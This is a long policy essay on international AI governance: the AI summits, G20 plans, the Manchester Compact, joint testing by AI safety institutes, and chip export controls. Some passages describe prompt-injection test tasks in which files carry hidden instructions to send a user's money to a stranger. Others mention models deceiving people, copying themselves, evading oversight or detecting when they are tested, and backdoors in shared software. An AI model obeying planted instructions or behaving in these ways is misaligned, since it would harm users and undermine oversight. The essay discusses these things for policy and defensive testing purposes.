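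Leaders met by video on the first day and adopted the Seoul Declaration. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists ten countries and the European Union as backers. These are the same governments that had agreed on safety testing at Bletchley Park without China. In the UK government's copy, the leaders call for cooperation "to protect and promote democratic values", which suits a like-minded group better than a meeting of rivals.

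Ministers met in person the next day, and Chinese officials joined them. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU then issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The United States, Britain, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates signed it, but China and Russia did not. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* noted that China had taken part in that day's discussions on safety, but did not explain why it had not signed.

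Objections to the phrase "democratic values" cannot explain why China did not sign the ministers' statement, because the ministers left that phrase out. They mentioned human rights and fundamental freedoms, but China had accepted those words at Bletchley Park. A more likely reason is that the ministers went further on testing. They recognised a role for governments in promoting "credible external evaluations" of frontier models built in their own countries, and they planned to share test data through their AI safety institutes. China had no such institute at the time. The hosts may also have settled the wording with their allies first and shown it to China late.

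The ministers described the dangers much more precisely than the Bletchley Declaration had. They said a model could pose a severe risk if it could meaningfully help terrorists or other non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Governments would work with companies and scientists to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe unless reduced, and they aimed to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. An agreed threshold would have given governments a standard for judging one another, which the Bletchley Declaration lacked.

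According to the UK government, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, including Zhipu, a Beijing developer of large language models. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the French summit, stating what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Zhipu probably would not have signed against the Chinese government's wishes, so the government seems to have been content for a company to accept limits that the government itself had not endorsed.

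Zhipu signed, but it had not published a framework by the time of the French summit. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put the company on a trade blacklist, alleging that it was helping to modernise China's armed forces, which Zhipu denied.

### Paris, February 2025

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and dropped "safety" from the title. President Emmanuel Macron, who co-chaired the summit with India, wanted to talk about investment, jobs, energy and AI that serves the public interest.

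The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) reflects those aims. Its priorities include closing digital divides, avoiding market concentration and making AI environmentally sustainable. Its one short paragraph on trust and safety praises the two earlier summits and names only one kind of risk, the danger to "information integrity". The statement does not mention catastrophic harm or biological weapons, and it does not include the thresholds that ministers had aimed to propose by then.

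China and India signed the statement, along with more than fifty other countries. It suited China because it favoured open AI models and a bigger role for the United Nations, both of which China had been asking for since 2023, and because it required no testing.

The United States and Britain declined to sign the statement. They had seen the wording beforehand, since the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) shows that the text was circulating on 7 February, three days before the summit opened. Washington published no detailed explanation, but in Paris JD Vance, the US vice-president, warned against paralysing the technology with regulation, as Stan (2026) recalls in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*. Vance also cautioned other countries against partnerships with authoritarian governments.

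A British government spokesperson raised nearly the opposite objection, that the statement was not clear enough about global governance and did not deal adequately with the harder questions of national security. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington, but many observers doubted this because Keir Starmer was then trying hard to get on with the new American administration. The complaint was still a fair description of the text. If both governments meant what they said, no redrafting would have satisfied them both, because Washington thought the statement leaned too far towards regulation and London found it too vague.

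### New Delhi, February 2026

India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit and aimed to spread AI's benefits to poorer countries. According to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), many participants also hoped middle powers could gain some influence over a technology that a few American and Chinese companies dominate.

The declaration came out a day later than expected. The United States, China, Britain and Russia endorsed it, according to the official release reproduced in The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) gives the first count as 86 countries and two international organisations, though some headlines gave it as 88 countries. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91.

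The declaration is not binding, and "secure and trusted AI" is one of its seven "pillars", alongside others such as economic growth, AI for science and training for workers. Its sponsors also stressed respect for national sovereignty, which helps to explain why the Trump administration could endorse it a year after refusing to endorse the Paris declaration. The administration had not dropped its opposition to international rules. Five months earlier, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally.

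The table shows which of the five governments endorsed each summit's main text, which for Seoul is the ministerial statement. "No" means that a government either refused to endorse the text or stayed away.

| | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| China | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
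| India | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Russia | No | No | No | Yes |

Only India endorsed all four. Countries are still willing to sign joint statements, and even Russia has now signed one, but the dangers of AI, their shared subject in 2023, have become a minor topic. The Seoul summit produced the most exact account of those dangers and had the fewest signatures, while the summit with the broadest agenda had the most.

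The hosts' aims explain why the summit statements weakened after the first summit at least as well as the presence of rivals does. France and India did not want a summit about catastrophe, and the guests signed what the hosts presented. Four summits are too few to establish that rivals weaken whatever they join, and China's endorsement of a warning of catastrophic harm at Bletchley Park is a counterexample.

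### The four principles of the Manchester Compact

Britain now wants to bring the subject back through the G20, a group of 19 large economies, the European Union and the African Union. It takes over the presidency for 2027. Andy Burnham said in September 2026 that he would use the year to seek a global agreement on AI, with Britain as an honest broker (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). He was also about to announce a partnership with the Pentagon on military AI (The Business Times, *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*), which might reasonably make Chinese diplomats doubt Britain's neutrality.

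On 30 November Burnham gave the plan its name and its contents. He told a committee of MPs that Britain's AI Security Institute, the renamed safety institute, had warned him that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, though the institute was "highly uncertain" about this. His particular worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four principles for a "Manchester Compact", and the transcript that Byrne (2026), one of the MPs who questioned him, published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* fills in some detail:

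1. People stay in control. AI does what they want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks they know of, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts check whether developers are managing those risks. Burnham suggested that the experts might work inside the companies.
4. AI serves good ends such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

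Burnham called this "the start of a conversation about global guardrails" and promised that the institute would publish details of new international standards before the G20 met in Miami in December.

The first principle should be the easiest to agree on, since China included human control in its own 2023 initiative. Incident reporting would require more of developers than the Bletchley Declaration did, but it resembles the rules for aircraft accidents and would reveal little about how a model works.

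Independent checks will be harder. Burnham cannot rely on them even at home, where cooperation with the institute is voluntary. The Business Times cited reports that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and Liam Byrne complained to Burnham that the company had redacted an evaluator's published evidence. It is difficult to see who would inspect a laboratory in Beijing if an American company can limit a friendly government's checks.

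There is an old disagreement behind the fourth principle. Burnham wants to keep powerful models away from bad actors, which open release makes impossible, but China says AI should be open. Jiang Chenghua, a vice-minister of commerce, told a G20 meeting in September that openness was inherent in AI's development and a good way to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026). Wu Zhaohui had made much the same case at Bletchley Park.

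### China, Russia and Saudi Arabia as members by right

Sunak chose whom to invite to Bletchley Park and had to defend inviting China for weeks. Burnham does not have to defend a similar choice, because China, Russia and Saudi Arabia already belong to the G20. Xi Jinping would also attend as an equal of the other leaders, which would avoid the protocol problem that may have kept a Chinese vice-minister out of the photograph in 2023.

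But the G20 works by consensus, so any member can block a text. Members can also allow a statement to pass but opt out of the parts they dislike, as China did with several paragraphs of a finance statement described in CADE's *G20 supports digital innovation while calling for stronger safeguards*. Burnham could announce a Compact this way, but if China opted out of the paragraph on independent checks, little that was new would remain.

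Membership by right also does not guarantee attendance at a summit. Trump said in 2025 that he would not invite South Africa to the summit he was hosting. Burnham told The Economist that British sanctions would keep Vladimir Putin out of Manchester (Hornung, 2026, *Burnham: Putin not invited to next year's G20 in Manchester*). Russia would still be a member, so its officials could reject a text that their president had been barred from discussing in person. At a G20 meeting in Atlanta in October, European diplomats refused to be photographed with Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, and the hosts cancelled the group picture.

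Saudi Arabia is a less obvious difficulty. It endorsed the Bletchley Park and Seoul texts but not the Paris one, and nothing in the four principles seems likely to offend it, as they leave out democracy and human rights, probably deliberately. Burnham was less careful in the accompanying statement, saying that "elected governments serving the public", which neither Saudi Arabia nor China has, must shape the future of AI.

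The G20 leaves out some countries that matter for AI. Singapore, Israel and the United Arab Emirates are not members, and the Netherlands, home of the chip-equipment maker ASML, is represented only through the EU. But a host can invite guests, and Burnham will probably want some of these countries to attend.

### American opposition and the Miami summit

The US government is the more immediate obstacle. Trump wrote in September 2026 that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts that post with Burnham's plan. Trump's administration opposes rules made by a group of countries, and especially new bodies to make them, though it does make other arrangements about AI, including the channel it agreed with China that September.

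It took that position to a meeting of G20 technology ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September. A White House official said beforehand that the United States would ask members not to create new institutions for governing AI, while Canada indicated it would argue for more attention to public trust and safety. The ministers adopted the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026). Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said every G20 member, including China and Russia, had endorsed them, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026).

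In the Carolina Principles, ministers agreed to use existing rules where they can, to consider the downsides of adopting a technology late, and to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies". They also agreed to limit new regulation to "novel considerations that existing legal frameworks cannot adequately address". The principles cover "emerging technologies" without naming AI, and they do not mention new bodies. They are therefore milder than a Bloomberg report in The Star suggested when it described them as telling governments to avoid new regulators for AI.

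That last clause may help Burnham. AI that improves itself without human involvement is clearly a novel consideration, so Britain can argue that the Compact fits within principles that Washington wrote. The sovereignty clause is much less helpful to him, because any member can cite it against outside inspection. At least one party to the Principles still saw a need for further cooperation. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, told Bloomberg after the meeting that governments would have to coordinate closely against new threats, including recent attacks by rogue AI models.

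China's statements at Chapel Hill suggest that it is more favourable than the United States to global rules but may object to Britain's institute writing them. Jiang said that China wanted a broadly agreed system of AI governance and supported the United Nations as the main channel for setting AI standards. In the same week a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster accused the United States of using safety limits to assert control over AI. When The Economist asked Burnham whether Britain could bring the two powers together on supervising AI, he said that it "feels challenging" but that he had to try.

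The Carolina Principles are up for formal adoption when G20 leaders meet at Trump's golf resort near Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. The United States has cut the agenda and has not invited the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, according to myportal.gr's *Δεν προσκαλούν τους επικεφαλής του ΔΝΤ και της Παγκόσμιας Τράπεζας στη G20*, a Greek summary of a Reuters report. Patrick (2026) reported in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* that American planners described the summit in July as a backdrop for a meeting between Trump and Xi. On 4 December Trump said he did not expect Putin to attend but that Russia and China would have some representation, according to myportal.gr's *Τραμπ: Νομίζω ότι ο Πούτιν δεν θα παραστεί στη Σύνοδο της G20*.

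Burnham intends to present his ideas at the 2027 G20. *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (The National, 2026) reports that his government also wants to build a "coalition of the willing" on AI regulation during its presidency, which seems to be his fallback. A coalition could start without unanimity and agree on stricter checks. But if the United States and China both refused to join, it would include hardly any of the companies whose models worry Burnham, and Britain would have repeated the second day at Bletchley Park with fewer participants.

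### Whether agreement needs a crisis

Chatham House argued in March 2026 that only a crisis will make a strong agreement on AI possible, and proposed drafting treaties in advance so that governments have them ready when one comes. Three years of summits give this view some support, since none of them produced binding commitments. Chatham House has also warned that UN talks on AI, which work by consensus, risk producing only the weak terms that every country will accept, though it grants that such talks show a willingness to talk and can make later cooperation easier.

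A crisis might help by raising the fear of catastrophe. In the race model of Roussel and colleagues, that fear makes both states pause.

The Chernobyl accident is probably the best historical evidence for drafting early. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government admitted it only after a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. On 26 September, governments adopted a convention that obliges them to warn each other of nuclear accidents whose effects could cross borders. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed it. Diplomats could work so fast because they built on guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published in 1984 and 1985, when few governments wanted a binding treaty. The convention required states to report accidents at nuclear facilities, civil or otherwise, but let them choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons.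 It also gave nobody a right to inspect.

Burnham's model also comes from a crisis. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico article, reports that he hopes to repeat what Gordon Brown did as host of the G20 after the 2008 crash. Leaders at the 2009 London summit pledged an extra $1.1 trillion for the world economy, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). Burnham has only warnings and a wave of cyberattacks to push leaders to act, whereas Brown had a financial collapse. Brown also had an existing group to call together when the banks failed, because G20 finance ministers had been meeting since 1999, mostly without drama. That is a good reason to hold summits even when they are uneventful.

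Turobov (2025), a researcher at Cambridge, argues for such steady work. He examined 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found no language of competition, race or rivalry in their passages on AI governance. He concludes that the group has quietly built up cooperation. This is a real finding about tone, but diplomats can keep rivalry out of a document by omitting whatever they disagree about. Regular meetings did not keep the United States involved either. In November 2025 the other members adopted a declaration in Johannesburg that covered AI, but the United States took no part, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*.

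A crisis can also drive rivals further apart. The COVID-19 pandemic killed millions of people, yet the American and Chinese governments spent much of it blaming each other. The World Health Organization's members took until May 2025 to adopt a pandemic agreement, and the United States stayed out.

An AI disaster might well go the same way, because it may be hard to tell who caused it. When an attack crippled Britain's work and pensions department in November 2026, Burnham said that AI tools had enabled it, but investigators did not yet know who was responsible. If a government suspects its rival, its fear of losing to that rival may rise along with its fear of catastrophe, and the race would go on. The first real crisis may also be a loss of control that nobody can reverse, and a treaty prepared in advance would not help then.

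Drafting agreements in advance still looks worthwhile, since it takes little work and, judging by Chernobyl, can save years. But it requires regular meetings, because China would have little reason to sign a treaty on reporting AI incidents that Western lawyers had written alone and that it first saw during an emergency. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guidelines were useful in 1986 partly because the Soviet Union was a member of the agency.

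The standards Britain has promised to publish before Miami could become such a draft if Chinese and American officials help revise them during 2027. The Manchester summit is not until 27 and 28 November of that year, and Burnham has already conceded that the world cannot wait that long to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

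## AI safety institutes and research shared between rivals

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to link their AI safety institutes. The network, which does not include China, has since run the largest joint tests of AI models by governments. Chinese scientists do contribute to two international documents on AI safety. A group of Western researchers has also worked out in some detail what else rivals could study together at little risk.

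### The network and its joint tests

The institutes first met as a network in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, and the membership was the same in July 2026. Germany and Italy, which had backed the plan in Seoul, take part only through the EU.

In December 2025 the group changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names that year. In October 2026 the American institute changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

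Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes have published three joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in November 2024. In February 2025, members tested two open-weight models, which anyone can download, in ten languages. The network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports 6,000 newly translated prompts and more than 130,000 prompts about cybersecurity. People who knew the languages caught errors in the automatic scoring, according to Singapore AISI's account of the same title.

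Members presented the largest test in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). It covered AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. One part covered fraud and leaks of private information. Singapore's institute gave two models simulated tools and about 1,500 tasks across nine languages. Some tasks were plainly malicious, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed by refusing. In others, the user made an innocent request, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passed if it ignored the instruction.

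The agents passed only about 40% of the tasks in English, and the better model passed about 57% in its best language, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Chatbots in the previous test had scored as high as 99%. But under the marking rules in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), an agent also failed if it refused an innocent request or, on some tasks, if it could not use its tools, so a low score does not necessarily mean that an agent was dangerous.

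The testers also had two other AI models mark the agents' work. These models disagreed with human markers in about 23% and 28% of cases, and were too lenient in most languages. In a separate cybersecurity part, the British, Australian and EU institutes found that faults in the test machines had affected between 13% and 40% of the tasks the agents failed. The institutes had set out to learn about testing rather than to rank models. They found that scores depend heavily on how the tests are run and marked, which any future agreement that relies on test scores will have to take into account.

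Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, reviewed the records of all three exercises and found no later one. The United States did not take part in the Vancouver test. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models, but there is no documented case of Kenya or Canada doing so. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the Vancouver test, and Singapore ran and scored them with its own instruments. Adan and colleagues see this as participation without much power. The same division of labour might be an advantage between rivals, because a country can supply tasks and translations without access to anyone else's models.

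Members have since concentrated on guidance. They had just finished their first document on best practice for outside testers when they met in Seoul in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### Why China is not a member

China did not join the plan in Seoul, and it had no national institute when the network first met, though some Chinese experts attended sessions in San Francisco as individuals. In *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, lists the explanations observers were offering in private. Chinese officials may have moved slowly, the organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or Beijing may have feared that it would set up an institute and still not be invited. DigiChina could not tell which explanation was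 right.

China had no institute in 2024, which explains its absence from the network that year but not since February 2025, when it presented one. Its continued absence does not necessarily reflect a decision about China in particular, since the network has admitted no new members and India, which announced its own institute in January 2025, is also outside. Still, most of the founders were governments that had addressed AI testing without China at Bletchley Park. The United States would probably also resist a Chinese application, since its Commerce Department has told the American institute to defend American interests abroad.

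Members tested models in Mandarin and Cantonese in February 2025 without an institute from China, according to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026). Canada's institute did the Cantonese translation and marking.

### China's counterpart

China presented its AI safety body, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris summit. In Chinese, the name puts development before safety. The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, so Chinese and foreign officials can agree about *anquan* while thinking of different dangers.

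Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) drew on dozens of interviews for *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. They describe the association as a coalition of existing organisations, centred on Tsinghua University in Beijing, that mainly represents China in talks with foreign institutes. Unlike the British and American institutes, it does not test models itself. Three of its members test models for answers that would damage the Chinese government's image and for dangers such as advice on making hazardous chemicals. Outsiders cannot always judge the quality of this work.

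The association's leading figures include Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who signed the call for tighter regulation before the Bletchley Park summit, and Xue Lan, a government adviser at Tsinghua. Yao told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that AI would eliminate humanity if people did nothing. Singer and colleagues believe that these experts are sincerely worried, but that the government backed them mainly to gain a place in international discussions. If so, the association may be much more useful for reaching Chinese scientists than for predicting what Beijing will require of Chinese companies.

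The association's members include the China Center for Information Industry Development, which belongs to the industry ministry. The center does some of its work for the military industry, which would also trouble a Western security official. Singer and colleagues were surprised by its membership and suspect that it provides administrative support or advocates for industrial development.

CnAISDA seems to have come closest to contact with the network at a closed meeting it held in Shanghai on 18 July 2026. More than 70 people came, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore and South Korea, according to Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). The account does not say whether any of them worked for a safety institute, and it reports no agreement.

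Yao told the meeting that isolation could not make AI safe, and called for open methods, shared standards and reproducible tests. The network's members want much the same, and had listed transparency and reproducibility among their agreed principles five months earlier in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. But the two sides have not announced any test that both will run. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that Chinese authorities began building their own safety benchmark in the same month as the Shanghai meeting. The benchmark is a standard set of tests for problems such as data leaks and false answers. If it and the network's methods develop separately, it may be impossible to compare their results.

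### Two scientific efforts that include Chinese experts

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the scientific review that governments commissioned at Bletchley Park. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February 2026, in time for the New Delhi summit. They review the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage them, and they make no policy recommendations. The 2025 edition had also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The 2026 edition covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI, partly to avoid duplicating the work of the United Nations' scientific panel.

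Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both at Tsinghua, were senior advisers. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, was one of the writers. China also nominated someone to the advisory panel. Its nominee for the first report was Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety expert advisory panel members*. The 2026 list of countries and organisations with nominees includes China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates but not the United States, although many American academics were writers or advisers.

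The panel can only comment, and Bengio's team decides what to include, so governments cannot remove findings they dislike, though they do not have to accept them. One finding that matters for joint testing is that models now more often detect when they are being tested, so testers can miss a dangerous ability before release.

The Singapore Consensus concerns what scientists should study next. It came out of a conference in Singapore in April 2025, which Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang helped plan with Bengio and several American academics. The first edition, published that May, divided safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems once they are in use. A second edition followed in 2026. The scientists compared sharing safety research to rival aircraft makers sharing knowledge about crashes.

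People from rival countries collaborated on both documents, but writing a review or a list of priorities does not require American and Chinese researchers to run experiments together or show each other their models.

### Four ways that joint research could go wrong

Many American and Chinese researchers work together directly. Bucknall and colleagues counted papers on AI safety by American researchers and found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner. China still held that place in 2022, the last complete year in their data. Most American safety papers had no foreign author. The data end in 2022, when the United States first imposed broad controls on the sale of advanced AI chips to China, so they cannot show whether the collaboration continued through the worst years of the relationship between the two countries.

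Universities tell their researchers to check foreign partners against sanctions lists and to ask about military links. Bucknall and colleagues thought such checks paid too little attention to the technology itself. In April 2025 they proposed asking about four risks that are particularly relevant to research on AI safety:

1. The work may advance everyone's capabilities. A method for making AI safer may also make it more useful or easier to sell, and a state that wanted such gains for itself would regret sharing them.
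2. It may help the rival more than oneself. A country that is ahead has most to fear here, because the rival may learn from its partner's staff and equipment as well as from the results.
3. It may expose secrets, including secrets that have nothing to do with AI. To estimate how much damage an AI cyberattack could do to a power grid, for example, researchers need to know the grid's weak points.
4. It may give the other side openings to do harm. A partner could hide a backdoor in shared software, or use computers lent for safety research to build something dangerous.

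The first two concerns are distinct. If a joint project improves American and Chinese models equally, the United States keeps its lead, but both countries have more dangerous AI. If it improves only the Chinese models, the United States loses ground, even if the world is no less safe. An American general would probably worry more about losing ground, and a scientist who fears loss of control would probably worry more about both countries having more dangerous AI.

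### Four areas of research and the verdict on each

Bucknall and colleagues then applied the four questions to four areas where people had already proposed or begun international work. The table shows their ratings.

| Area | Advances everyone | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
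| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification methods suit cooperation between rivals because they confirm a claim that someone has already made. An inspector who asks only whether a company trained its model on a particular dataset, as it claims, learns yes or no, while one who asks what data the company used may uncover something valuable. Governments can also agree in advance what an inspector may see, as members of the Open Skies Treaty did when they limited the resolution of their aerial cameras.

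Most of the remaining risks come from the equipment. Designing a chip that reports how a data centre is using it may require detailed knowledge of existing chips, and inspectors on site may learn how the owner secures the building. A partner might also build in a hidden flaw so that it can fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. But many of the methods are immature, and mathematical proofs of how software behaves do not yet work for large language models in open-ended situations.

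Shared protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident, a format for reporting one, or a standard for protecting a model from theft. The paper rates them the best area for cooperation between rivals because they mostly record what both sides already know. It also counts international reviews of evidence as protocols, which would include the International AI Safety Report. The main danger is political, since governments and companies sometimes use technical standards to favour their own industries. China has done this, but the paper treats such cases as the exception, and the most influential standards bodies still work.

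Infrastructure means the computers and software that researchers use. Sharing software for testing AI is fairly harmless, and the network's members already use programs that Britain and Singapore wrote. Sharing a computing centre is riskier, because a partner could use it to train a dangerous model.

Evaluations, or tests of what a model can do, vary most in how safely rivals can share them. Rivals could safely work together on tests for bias or false statements. Tests for weapons-related dangers are much harder to share. To find out whether a model could help an amateur make a pathogen, testers need questions about the steps at which amateurs fail, and experts who know the right answers. A good set of questions is therefore a partial guide to making the weapon, and it may also reveal what the government that wrote it knows.

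Testers also try to get the best performance out of a model, and a rival can use the same techniques to improve its own. For example, telling a model to think step by step greatly raised its scores on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. Even a precise score for a dangerous ability can help someone trying to increase it. Friendly governments face these problems too. Canada's institute argued in 2026 for as much openness as possible between testers, but advised them to withhold questions about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, as UK AISI reports.

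By these standards, China could have joined much of the network's work in 2025 without endangering anyone. The tests on language and fraud used largely public questions and simulated tools, and the results were meant for publication, though the cybersecurity parts would have needed more care. China's absence was probably due more to politics than to secrecy.

Bucknall and colleagues did not measure the benefits of cooperation, so an area can get a good rating simply because the partners share very little. All the authors also work at Western institutions, and Chinese officials might rate some risks differently. For instance, they could see an American proposal to put reporting devices on chips as a way of spying on Chinese data centres.

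### A common test with no exchange of models

Suppose the institutes of two hostile states agree on a procedure for testing whether AI agents obey malicious instructions hidden in a document. They specify how many attempts an agent gets at each task, how much text it may produce, what counts as a pass, and how many results a person must check. Each institute then tests its own country's models at home and decides which results to publish.

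This would probably not advance everyone's capabilities much. Developers might train their models to do well on the test, but that would mostly make their agents harder to hijack. Such agents would also sell better, so the gain is partly commercial.

If one institute knew better ways to get an agent to complete tasks, its rival might gain more. The two could avoid this by using only published techniques, but they would then underestimate what the best models can do. The institutes would expose few secrets, because hidden instructions are a familiar problem with many published examples. Neither side touches the other's models or computers, so either could harm the other only through software they share, which both can inspect.

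If two states agreed on how to mark safety tests, their results would be comparable. Suppose human markers would pass an agent on 40% of its tasks, and an automatic judge's marks differ from theirs on 23% of tasks, as happened in the Vancouver test. The agent's score would be 63% if all the judge's errors were lenient and 17% if all were harsh. Without an agreed marking method, two states with equally safe agents could therefore publish very different scores.

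Even with a common procedure, either state could test a weaker model than its best one or invent the results. The institutes would need a way to verify that a published score came from the model in question, and researchers are still developing such methods. Without verification, the arrangement would do little to stop a government from cheating, though it would still help two governments that wanted to understand each other.

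If the danger were pathogens rather than hidden instructions, the institutes could still agree on how many experts mark each answer and how to report uncertainty, but each would have to write its own questions and keep them secret. This would make the scores much harder to compare. Each side would still know that the other was looking for the danger, if it believed what the other said.

### When safety research makes AI more capable

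Opponents of sharing safety research can point to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers developed it partly to make AI do what people want, but it also made chatbots much more useful. A government that shared such a method with a rival for safety reasons would also have helped the rival build a better product.

Bucknall and colleagues accept that this happens but reply that it depends on the area of research. They are right about verification and protocols, but their answer holds partly because of the areas they chose. None of the four is research into how to train a safe model, where safety and capability are hardest to separate. Such research includes much of what the Singapore Consensus calls building trustworthy systems, and it may matter most for preventing a loss of control. The objection therefore still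 applies to sharing this research.

The security case against research with rivals is weaker where scientists publish freely. Chinese researchers can read an American paper whether or not they helped write it, so collaboration adds risk only through what they learn beyond the published text. They usually learn little extra at a university, but they could learn a great deal at a leading AI company, since these companies no longer publish how they train their best models.

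Isolation also has drawbacks. In 2026 NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences, refused papers from certain Chinese scholars and barred them from reviewing because of American sanctions, according to CoinGeek's *Chinese groups push for neutral global AI governance*. The China Association for Science and Technology and other Chinese bodies then shunned the conference. A rule aimed at particular scholars ended up creating some distance between many other people at the kind of event where safety researchers meet. The network had held talks alongside NeurIPS a few months earlier.

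Isolation may also make the tests worse, though the evidence is thin. Adan and colleagues note that the automatic judges in the Vancouver test were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and no Indian institute took part to help with the first two. But Mandarin was not among the languages where the judges did worst, so the absence of a Chinese institute did no obvious damage.

A more serious problem is that Western governments know little about how carefully Chinese developers test their most capable models, and a system that escaped control in Shanghai would not stay in China. This is a good reason to share testing methods that both sides would be willing to publish anyway, but not to share test questions about making pathogens, which would be just as useful to a terrorist even if relations between Washington and Beijing were excellent.

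## Chip controls, Pax Silica and the Gulf monarchies

Export controls are the part of alliance politics on AI that has the force of law. A company that ships a restricted chip to China without a licence can face heavy fines, and its managers can go to prison, whereas governments face no penalty for ignoring a summit declaration. The controls are also China's main grievance, as Wu Zhaohui hinted at Bletchley Park.

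### Why anyone can control advanced chips

Anyone with a copy of an AI model can duplicate it, but very few companies can make the chips used to train one. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. TSMC relies on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron supply other essential equipment, and SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea are American treaty allies, and Taiwan depends on American arms.

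The United States also claims authority over some foreign-made goods. Under its foreign direct product rule, a chip made in Taiwan can fall under American law if the factory used American software or equipment, as every leading factory does. The United States can therefore stop TSMC from supplying a Chinese customer without asking Taiwan's government. It has less power over Dutch and Japanese machines that contain few American parts, so it needed those two governments to restrict exports themselves.

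### Two rounds of controls and a world in three tiers

The controls began on 7 October 2022, when Biden's Commerce Department required a licence to sell China any chip that exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. The department also restricted chipmaking equipment and stopped Americans from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips.

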